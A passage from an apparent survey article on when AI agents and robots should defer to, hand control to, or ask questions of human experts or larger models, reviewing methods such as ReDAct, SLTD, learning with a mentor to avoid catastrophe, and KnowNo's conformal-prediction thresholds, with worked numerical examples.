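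The evidence from people is more favourable. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which they interrupted whenever a robot requested help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found more pairs of cards, 33 against 21 and 18, and had fewer interruptions, 8 against 10 and 22. When they stopped playing and watched all three robots, the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. The study is small, and its robots could stand still while they waited, which a car in traffic can't do. But its participants did have to switch between tasks, and their card-game scores directly measure how much switching disrupted their other work.

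### When the agent has never met the expert

All the methods above let the system observe the expert during training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an agent that has mastered its training tasks alone and gets access to an expert only later, when the tasks have changed. At every step, a coordination policy chooses whether the agent or the expert acts, so it has to determine when to return control to the agent as well as when to hand it to the expert. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a robot arm.

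It is hard to choose between candidate policies without an expert to test them with. Danesh and colleagues use the agent itself as a stand-in for the expert, since it does well on the training tasks, and a weakened copy, trained on only a few of those tasks, as a stand-in for the agent. If the copy does about as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will on the new ones, a policy that divides the work well between the copy and the agent should also divide it well between the agent and the real expert. Producing such a copy requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable copy, so the results probably make the approach look better than it is.

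They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods. Each policy's score was its task reward minus a penalty for every step the expert took, averaged over a range of penalty sizes. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. One of the stronger methods called the expert at random, with a fixed probability chosen using the weakened copy.

The methods also performed far worse than the oracle, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the real expert on the new tasks. To find out why, the researchers replaced one part of each method at a time. Choosing among the same candidates with the real expert and tasks made little difference in most environments, which suggests that the weakened copy is a good substitute. Using the oracle's candidates instead improved results substantially in 10 environments. The original candidates were mostly thresholds on the agent's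 confidence or on how unusual a situation looked, and these rules seem too simple to identify when an expert is useful. The best oracles usually took the agent's raw observations as input instead of relying only on its internal signals.

Calling the expert at random might do much worse if switching were penalized. YRC-Bench penalizes each step under the expert's control but not the switch itself. A rule that calls the expert with probability $p$ at each step switches control with probability $2p(1-p)$. With $p=0.3$, that is about 42 switches in 100 steps. The benchmark's experts are all programs, but no human expert would tolerate switching that often.

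### Passing single steps to a larger language model

Switches are much cheaper when one language model passes steps to another. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues' *ReDAct* (2026), a small model chooses each action by default and passes uncertain steps to a larger, more expensive one. The small model first reasons in writing and then names an action. If the action consists of $n$ tokens, to which the model gave probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the uncertainty is

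$$u=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

An action of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has an uncertainty $u$ of 0.40. When $u$ exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons about the situation from scratch and chooses the action, after which the small model resumes control. The researchers call this measure perplexity, and it worked better when they calculated it on the action than on the reasoning.

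They set the threshold on 100 practice episodes that the small model completed alone, so that an average of five steps per episode exceeded it. On the test episodes, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, an average of 3.6 steps exceeded it, because the large model's actions had changed the situations that the small model encountered next. A threshold set on one model's episodes can therefore be wrong once two models share control.

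The main test was 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text:

| Who chooses the actions | Success | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, deferring at random | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Small model, deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Deferring about 15% of steps was enough to match the large model at just over a third of the cost. But deferring at random produced most of the improvement, and using the uncertainty signal added only 3.8 points, not much more than the statistical error. In MiniGrid, a simpler maze task, deferral raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95%, compared with 99% for the large model.

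Handing back after each step may also be the wrong pattern. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, switch to the large model at most once per task and leave it in control until the end. Their system adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, into a running total $R$. It hands over when

$$\pi\,F(R)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\pi$ is the estimated probability that the large model can do the task at all, and $F(R)$ is the probability, if it can, that the trouble so far is enough to justify a handover. A task that neither model is likely to complete therefore stays with the cheaper one. To train the system, they run each model once on every task. If only the large one succeeds, another model reads the failed attempt and marks roughly when a handover would have helped.

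In a simulation with equal spending, the permanent handover succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, against 63.0% for a rule that deferred single steps based on the latest sign of trouble. The simulation somewhat favours a lasting handover, because a run of mistakes leaves the agent in a bad state from which the large model is more likely to recover. On ALFWorld, Lei and Huang's method had the highest success rate of the learned policies they compared, but that was only 48.5%, with much smaller models than ReDAct's.

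The case for fewer, longer handovers is stronger when the recipient is a person. A large language model can reread the whole history of a task within seconds for a small fee, whether or not it chose the previous action. Suppose a person needs a minute to catch up on the task and five seconds to choose each action. Four separate steps take her over four minutes if she has to catch up each time, while four steps in a row take 80 seconds. She will also tire, and may pay less attention if most of the handovers are unnecessary.

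The uncertainty signal can also bring a person in late. In ALFWorld, ReDAct deferred mostly late in the episode, because the small model became less certain as it went further astray. A person called in at that point has more to read and a worse situation to repair, and may be unable to reverse some of the earlier steps.

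## Handing over before a mistake that cannot be undone

An agent that waits before asking for help learns more about whether it needs any, but the help may then come too late. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier and may have the wrong account number. A payment to the wrong account costs the company 20, and a colleague's help costs 1. If the agent asks before paying, she corrects the number and the company loses none of the payment. If it asks only after the supplier complains, she can recover only a quarter of the money.

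If the chance of a wrong number is 10%, asking early saves 2 on average and costs 1, a net gain of 1.0. Asking late costs 1 only if the payment has gone wrong, and then recovers 5, so the average gain is $0.1\times(5-1)=0.4$. If the chance is 2%, asking early loses 0.6 and asking late gains 0.08. Asking early is better when the chance of a wrong number is above 1 in 16. If the colleague could recover 90% of the money, that threshold would be 1 in 3. If she could recover all of it, the agent should always wait for the complaint.

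When an agent should ask for help depends on how easily a failure can be undone as well as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. They recommend estimating the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected outcome if someone intervenes now minus the expected outcome if the agent continues.

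Waiting helps if evidence arrives before the irreversible step. Suppose the agent can first compare the account number with an old invoice. Half the time the numbers match and the chance of an error falls to 2%; otherwise it rises to 18%. The agent can ask early only when the numbers differ, which gains 2.6, and rely on late help when they match, which gains 0.08. The average gain is 1.34, compared with 1.0 for asking at once. An invoice that arrives after the payment can't improve this decision.

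Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly help loses its value to an agent. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at set points in the agent's work. On a tool-use benchmark, when the missing information was the goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time if the information came 10% of the way through, 50% if it came at 30%, and 40% if it never came. So by 30%, only about a quarter of the benefit was left. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, but supplying it at 90% was worse than no help, with success at 25% rather than 33%. Each of these figures comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model. On coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint still helped at 90%.

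In these experiments, the agent received a fact and stayed in control. A person who takes over inherits the same half-finished work, so the value of a handover probably falls in a similar way.

### Estimating the effect of one more step

A medical treatment can seem to work for months before its harm appears. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes SLTD, a method for deciding when treatment software should defer to a clinician. SLTD leaves the software unchanged, since regulations may prevent a hospital from adapting it. It learns from the hospital's past records because experimenting on patients would be unsafe.

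At each step, SLTD compares deferring now with delaying the deferral by one step. Let $V_0(s)$ be the expected total of future rewards for a patient in state $s$ if the clinician chooses the treatment now, and $V_{\text{tar}}(s)$ the total if the software does. Both totals assume that the system follows its deferral rule from the next step on. With a cost $c$ for each deferral, the system defers when

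$$P\big(V_{\text{tar}}(s)<V_0(s)-c\big)>\tau.$$

The rule uses a probability because the records leave the effects of each treatment uncertain. SLTD draws many models of how patients respond, giving more weight to those that fit the records, and calculates the share in which deferring now is better. If deferring is better in 70 of 100 models and $\tau$ is 0.6, the clinician decides. The calculation works backwards from the last step, like the recursion for switching drivers. It uses a separate model for each step, since a patient's response can change over time.

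A simulation with eight states illustrates why looking ahead matters. Every state gives a reward of 1 except state 6, which gives −5. In states 2, 3 and 4, the software tends to choose the action that makes state 6 more likely, but the immediate reward is still 1. A rule based on the immediate reward therefore defers only in state 6, after the damage is done, whereas SLTD defers earlier, in states 2, 3 and 4.

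Joshi and colleagues also tested SLTD on a diabetes simulator and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In the simulator, each virtual patient's physiology gradually changed over 24 hours. In the first HIV study, deferring meant moving to the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend. In the second, the software used a therapy typical for subtype C of the virus, and deferring meant using one that clinicians had chosen for patients with subtype M. The table gives the total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets:

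| Who decides | Eight-state simulation | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| SLTD using immediate rewards only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
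| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

In the first HIV study, SLTD did better than the expert by an amount within the margin of error, but it needed the expert for only a third of the decisions. Using only immediate rewards made results barely worse on diabetes, where insulin acts quickly, but much worse on HIV. Pre-emptive deferral is therefore most useful when harm appears long after the decision that caused it.

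No people made the expert decisions in these tests. The diabetes clinician was another learned program, and the HIV experts were fixed therapies. SLTD assumes that whoever takes over will act as the expert did in the records, but a clinician who takes over a patient halfway through a failing treatment may act differently. The HIV results also depended on allowing for uncertainty about how patients respond. When Joshi and colleagues used a single model instead of many, the total reward fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first study and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second.

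Similarly, in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025), an expert can supply an early part of a generated sequence, such as a few words of a text, so that the model doesn't build on an early mistake when it generates the rest.

### When a single mistake is final

SLTD can learn from records of what happened after bad decisions. An agent in a new environment has no such records, and it cannot safely find out whether an action is disastrous by trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what such an agent can achieve if it can consult an expert, called the mentor.

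At each of $T$ steps the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product over all steps. If $m_t$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ the agent's, the agent's regret is

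$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m_t)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. An agent that causes one fatal accident in a million steps could easily meet that standard. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, with the share of steps on which it asks for help approaching zero.

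Their first theorem is that no algorithm can achieve both in general. In the worst case, any agent whose query rate falls to zero has regret approaching 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places situations on a line and cuts it into sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two possible actions. In each section, one action is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose in another. An agent that faces a million steps and asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it will choose the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake carries little risk, but the risks add up to about 11, which leaves less than one chance in 70,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

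The outcome is different if the mentor's choices follow a learnable pattern. For example, if one action is safe below some cut-off and the other above it, the agent learns about many sections from each answer. The second theorem assumes that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's. The family must have a finite VC dimension, and the situations must not be too concentrated in one region. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero. With a stricter limit on the family, the situations can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary.

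The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation when asked before, and otherwise asks her.

Learning the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each one. If a single number describes each situation, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, a thousandfold increase in $T$ raises the bound on the number of mistakes tenfold and lowers the bound on the risk of each a hundredfold. The bound on the total risk therefore falls tenfold.

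### Irreversible environments

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in an environment where there are some states they can't return from. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which.

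Some definitions of regret hide such a mistake because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, therefore counts as behaving optimally. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

They prove that the average regret per step and the query rate can still approach zero. The key step is to show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. "Catastrophe" here includes ending up in a different state from the one the mentor's action would have led to. If the total risk of this over a million steps is at most 0.001, and each step's reward is at most 1, the agent loses at most about 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per step.

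These guarantees take hold slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the query rate shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n=1$ and about 4 million times as many when $n=10$. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything from the mentor.

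Both papers assume a mentor who answers before the agent has to act, so their guarantees don't hold if she is absent or answers too late. The theorems don't require her to be safe, but because regret is relative to her, an agent with zero regret is no safer than she is. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is nearly always safe. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. The radiologists whose specificity fell by 11 points during a morning would not meet this assumption.

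The other main premise is that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le G\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $G$ is a constant. In words, using her answer from a nearby situation adds only a little risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk in fact jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the images would have to place the two spots far apart.

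The premise is harder to satisfy for a software agent. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the live one. An agent that measures similarity by wording would treat the dangerous command as familiar and run it without asking. The agent must recognise unfamiliar situations without error, which no current method can do, though it doesn't need to know the right description of every situation. In YRC-Bench, simple rules that called the expert when a situation looked unusual did far worse than policies trained with the expert. The theory still needs some premise of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

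### Choosing when to stop waiting

An agent can also hand over too early, before there is any evidence of trouble. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats handover as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which a decision-maker receives evidence over time and chooses when to act. A small language model writes an answer in $T$ steps and can pass the task to a larger model at any point. Let $b$ be the current probability that the small model's finished answer will be right, and $q$ the probability that the larger model's answer will be right. The penalty is $L$ for a wrong answer, $\gamma$ for a handover and $\kappa$ for each further step the small model takes.

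Handing over at step $t$ costs $\gamma+(1-q)L$ on average, and finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$. If these were the only options, the small model should hand over when

$$b<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

At the last step, this reduces to the earlier rule for a fallible expert. Shaikh simulated 40-step answers with $q=0.9$, $L=1$, $\gamma=0.15$ and $\kappa=0.002$, which give a threshold of 0.83 at the first step and 0.75 at the last. The simulated small model was right on 60% of tasks, so the rule handed over 62% of all tasks at the first step.

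That is too early, because the small model can write one more step and decide again. Another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may settle whether to hand over. When Shaikh included this option and worked backwards from the end, the thresholds stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when they jumped to 0.75. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, while the simpler rule handed over 68% and reached 93.4%. Both accuracies are higher than the larger model's 90%, partly because Shaikh assumes that tasks that are hard for the small model are no harder than others for the larger one.

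SLTD did better by deferring early because, in its eight-state simulation, each step under the software's control can bring the patient closer to harm. Shaikh's policy does better by waiting, since the small model does no harm until it delivers an answer and the larger model is as likely to succeed at step 39 as at step 1. If each step of delay also lowered the larger model's chance of success by one percentage point, the penalty for waiting before a handover would rise from 0.002 to 0.012 per step. When Shaikh raised the penalty for a step to 0.02, the optimal policy handed over almost every task immediately.

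The policy depends on a good estimate of $b$. Let $\hat b$ be the system's estimate. For a single choice between handing over and finishing alone, at the threshold where the two cost the same, Shaikh proves that

$$\text{excess cost}\le L\;\mathbb{E}\big[|b-\hat b|\big].$$

If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average and a wrong answer costs 1, the excess cost is at most 0.05 per task. If a mistake costs 20, as in the payment example, the excess can reach 1, the same as the cost of asking for help. At any other threshold, the bound needs an extra term. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 at the last step of the simulation, a true probability of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 lead to an excess cost of 0.26.

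Calibration alone doesn't make this excess small, because calibrated estimates can still fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Wrong answers that look right are the most harmful. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers in the simulation resemble successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because the failures looked safe.

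Shaikh also tested handover with two Qwen coding models on 257 programming tasks, using a constant threshold instead of the optimal schedule. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model could hand over while writing, the two solved 74.7%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The two models together wrote about as many tokens as the small one would have written alone. A rule that waited for the small model's finished answer solved 75.0% but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Token counts understate the computation used in handovers, because the larger model needs more computation per token.

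In this test, the system's early estimates were barely better than chance. Near the start of its work, it gave a randomly chosen successful answer a higher estimate than a failed one 51% of the time, compared with 76% at the end. An agent that faces an irreversible step early in its work may therefore have almost no basis for deciding whether to hand over.

In such cases, the type of action may be a better guide to when to hand over than the agent's confidence. Lin and colleagues describe *capability gating*, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations from an agent before it starts work. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, and handing over to a person who can reliably prevent it causes a loss of 1. Always handing over wastes at most 1 per action, while an agent that relies on confidence estimates that are off by 0.01 on average could waste as much as 10.

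## Robots and navigation agents that ask for help

An agent that hands over control only has to decide when to do so, because the person then chooses the actions. An agent that asks for help stays in control, so it must also decide what to ask, understand the answer and act on it. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup and finds three. If it hands over control, as agents do in YRC-Bench, its owner steers it to the right cup. If it asks her which cup she wants, answering "the one by the sink" takes her only a second, but the robot could misunderstand and go to the wrong sink.

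*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes direct interventions, such as taking the wheel of a self-driving car, from indirect ones, such as telling the car to stop. The command to stop works only if the car interprets it correctly.

Their task, VNLA, takes place in 3D scans of real homes. An agent that sees only through a camera gets an instruction such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". It can ask an advisor, a program that knows the map and the agent's position, for the next few moves on the shortest route, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". If each answer covers $k$ moves, and answers may cover a share $\tau$ of the $T$ moves allowed, the help budget is $B=\tau T/k$ requests. With $T=25$, $k=4$ and $\tau=0.4$, $B$ is 2.5, so the agent is allowed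 either two or three help requests, with equal probability.

To teach the agent when to ask, the researchers wrote rules that use the map during training. The agent should ask if it has strayed too far from the shortest path, finds its possible moves almost equally likely, has stayed in one place too long, or is about to leave the goal. It should also ask if it has at least as many requests left as moves. A network then learned to imitate these decisions without the map. In unfamiliar homes, the agent completed 34.5% of tasks using the network and 35.0% using the rules.

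*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) made help harder to get. In its simulator, HANNA, the helpers are programs placed at certain locations that detect the agent only when it is close and have directions for only certain routes. A helper gives directions originally written by a person, with a picture of where to stop. The directions may lead only part of the way, and the agent must then search by itself or find another helper.

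The HANNA teacher marks where the agent should have asked for help only after an attempt is over, because whether an agent is lost depends on what it would do next. It marks places after which the agent never got closer to its target, and places where the agent was uncertain and preferred a wrong move, unless it had already asked there. Training also penalised repeating an earlier mistake in the same place, which cut the share of requests made at previously visited places from 40% to 21%.

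The table gives success rates in unfamiliar homes. Under the simple schedule, the VNLA agent used up all its requests at the start, and the HANNA agent asked for help every five steps.

| When the agent asks | VNLA | HANNA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| On a simple schedule | 20.0% | 34.4% |
| At random | 25.1% | 37.1% |
| When the learned policy decides | 34.5% | 47.5% |

Asking at random gave about two thirds of the benefit in VNLA and three quarters in HANNA, so the help itself mattered more than its timing. In HANNA, understanding the help mattered more still. When the researchers made the agent follow every answer perfectly, success rose from 47.5% to 83.6%, and the agent needed 3.2 requests per task instead of 5.8. In VNLA, an advisor who took control did no better than one who gave directions, probably because the directions used a few fixed phrases. (Nguyen and Daumé later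 recommended a deterministic re-run of their tests for comparisons, and report that their conclusions still hold.)

### A confidence threshold or a learned habit of asking

Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019), in *Just Ask*, studied agents that follow written directions, which can be ambiguous, as "Walk through the doorway" is when there are two doors. Their agents can ask only which move to make next, and a simulated user replies with the correct move in the agent's own format. The agents therefore don't have to interpret the answer, but they still have to decide when to ask.

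One agent asks for help when the probabilities of its two most likely moves differ by less than a threshold $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it asks when the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35 but not when they are 0.60 and 0.20. At this threshold, asking raised its success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 47.1% to 63.3%, with an average of 0.96 questions per task. This is consistent with the paper's headline claim that one question raises success by at least 15%. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the agent asked roughly two questions per task and succeeded 80.7% of the time.

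The other agent uses reinforcement learning and treats asking as one more action, with a penalty for each question. It was less successful than the threshold agent for about the same number of questions, but only as long as the answers were reliable:

| Wrong answers | Threshold: success | Threshold: questions | Reinforcement learning: success | Reinforcement learning: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
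| None | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

The learned agent kept its success rate steady by asking more than twice as many questions, which a real user might not tolerate. The simulated mistakes were also fairly mild, because wrong answers tended to point close to the right direction.

### KnowNo: from a success rate to a threshold

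Both agents have a setting that lets the user accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer questions, but the user can't know in advance what success rate each value will give. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose the success rate and then calculates a threshold that guarantees it under certain conditions.

KnowNo is for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. As *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out, the robot cannot verify which one the user means, so it can only limit how often it guesses wrong.

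The language model writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, and because the model would otherwise split its probability among many wordings of the same action.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options likely to include the right one. It requires a calibration set of $N$ past cases with known correct answers. If the model gave the correct option in case $i$ a probability $f_i$, that case has the score $\kappa_i=1-f_i$. For a success rate of $1-\epsilon$, let $\hat q$ be the score in position

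$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If only one survives, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among the survivors, and if the right action isn't among them, she stops the robot.

Suppose the target is 80% and the model gave the correct options in nine calibration cases probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each case's score is one minus that probability. The position is $\lceil 10\times0.8\rceil=8$, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.70, so the threshold is $1-0.70=0.30$. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot puts it in the microwave.

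The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, because the probability assigned to its correct option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. That probability falls below 0.30 only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 20% of the time. So the robot keeps the correct option at least 80% of the time, and then either takes that action or lets the person choose it.

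This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, which sets KnowNo apart from Chow's rule. A poor model gives correct options low probabilities, so the threshold falls, more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the planning success rate stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

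The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a lower success rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and calibrate for a rate above the target. To be 99% sure of a success rate of 85%, they would have to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

### Several steps

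A guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for the whole task. If the correct action is kept as an option 95% of the time at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, it is kept at all ten only about 60% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

KnowNo treats a whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability that the model assigned to the correct action at any step. A task whose correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.4. The method calculates the threshold from these scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If a task's lowest probability is above the threshold, so are all the others, and the correct action remains an option at every step. The robot then takes the correct action each time, with or without help, so it stays on the path that the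 calibration describes. Longer tasks tend to have lower scores, which lower the threshold and make the robot ask more questions.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo mainly with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their sum reaches a target. They adjusted that target so that both rules had the same planning success rate:

| Task | Planning success without help | Planning success with either rule | Requests with KnowNo | Requests with the simpler rule |
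|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 41% | 76% | 58% of steps | 72% of steps |
| Kitchen tasks, one decision | 62% | 87% | 67% of tasks | 81% of tasks |

In the reported results, KnowNo reduced help by 10% to 24% overall compared with the baselines. These seem to be percentage points, since the drop from 72% to 58% is given as 14%. The reduction is relative to another rule that asks for help often. In the sorting task, the robot with KnowNo still needed help at some point in 92% of trials.

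### When the guarantee's conditions fail

The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it also has to recognise objects and carry out its plans. This would fall short for a user who wanted 85% of tasks completed.

Lin and colleagues note that the guarantee is also an average over cases, and holds only if the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. An average can hide a dangerous pattern. If 5% of a robot's tasks involve the microwave, it could choose the metal bowl for all of them and still meet an 85% target.

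Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tested what happens when new cases come from a different source. They trained a small language model to plan in a simulated grid world and applied KnowNo's rule with a target of 95%. Before training, the model was so poor that it asked for help at every step, which satisfied the guarantee but made the planner useless. Ordinary training cut requests to 12.7% of steps. Adding a penalty for cases in which a wrong action remained a candidate alongside the correct one cut them to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without help from 41% to 50%.

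The researchers then kept the old threshold but replaced the keys, balls and boxes with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, and used a smaller grid. Across 80 missions, the ordinary model succeeded on 95.1% and the one with the extra penalty on 98.1%, so both still met the target. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because the new missions seem to have been easier. The ordinary model completed 59% of the new missions without help, compared with 41% of the old ones. A robot is more likely to miss its target in a home that is more confusing than the places where its makers calibrated it.

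The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly. If the robot asks about a share $h$ of single-decision tasks and she chooses wrongly in a share $e$ of those, success is guaranteed only at

$$1-\epsilon-he.$$

If a robot has a target success rate of 85%, asks for help on 67% of tasks, and gets wrong answers to 10% of those requests, it succeeds on 78% of tasks. A stricter target can't fully compensate, because the robot then asks the same fallible person more questions. Even if it asked about every task, it would succeed on only 90%.

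If several actions are acceptable, the proof requires the person to choose the one the model considers most likely. For example, if she wants a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite, she must choose whichever the model ranks higher. The robot therefore lists the options from most to least likely and asks her to take the first acceptable one. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful help in their experiments and scripted the preferences in the sorting task, so they did not test how people would actually answer. The results from *Just Ask* suggest that wrong answers could make any rule that asks at a fixed level of confidence perform considerably worse.

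### What to ask

The options KnowNo has not ruled out determine what it asks. An agent searching a house has more possible questions to choose from, and some are much more useful than others. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to fetch a particular object after a vague request such as "Bring the cup". The model can ask whether the object has a certain appearance, location or size, and a language model given the identity of the target answers yes or no.

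Training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing the task, for intermediate steps and for useful questions. A language model was also used to identify in advance which questions would narrow down the target. If four cups are on one table, the agent gets a reward for asking "Is it the red cup?" but not for asking "Is it on the table?" The agent also loses reward for each question beyond a set limit.

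The agent completed 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms and 65.2% of new tasks that required more questions than those in training. The same model trained on 40,000 demonstrations completed 48.2% and 34.1%. Without the reward for good questions, the success rates were 34.9% and 16.5%. But the agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in unfamiliar rooms, and versions with a larger budget succeeded more often.

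Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, put a different price on each type of question. In principle, a question is worth the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the target, but nobody can calculate that for a real house. They instead had a language model rate how useful different details were in directions written by people. The resulting prices were 0.240 for asking the way, 0.182 for the object's appearance, 0.162 for the room and 0.103 for confirming that an object is the right one. A successful search scores

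$$e^{-\text{total price}},$$

and a failed one scores 0. Success after asking for the room and the way is therefore worth 0.67.

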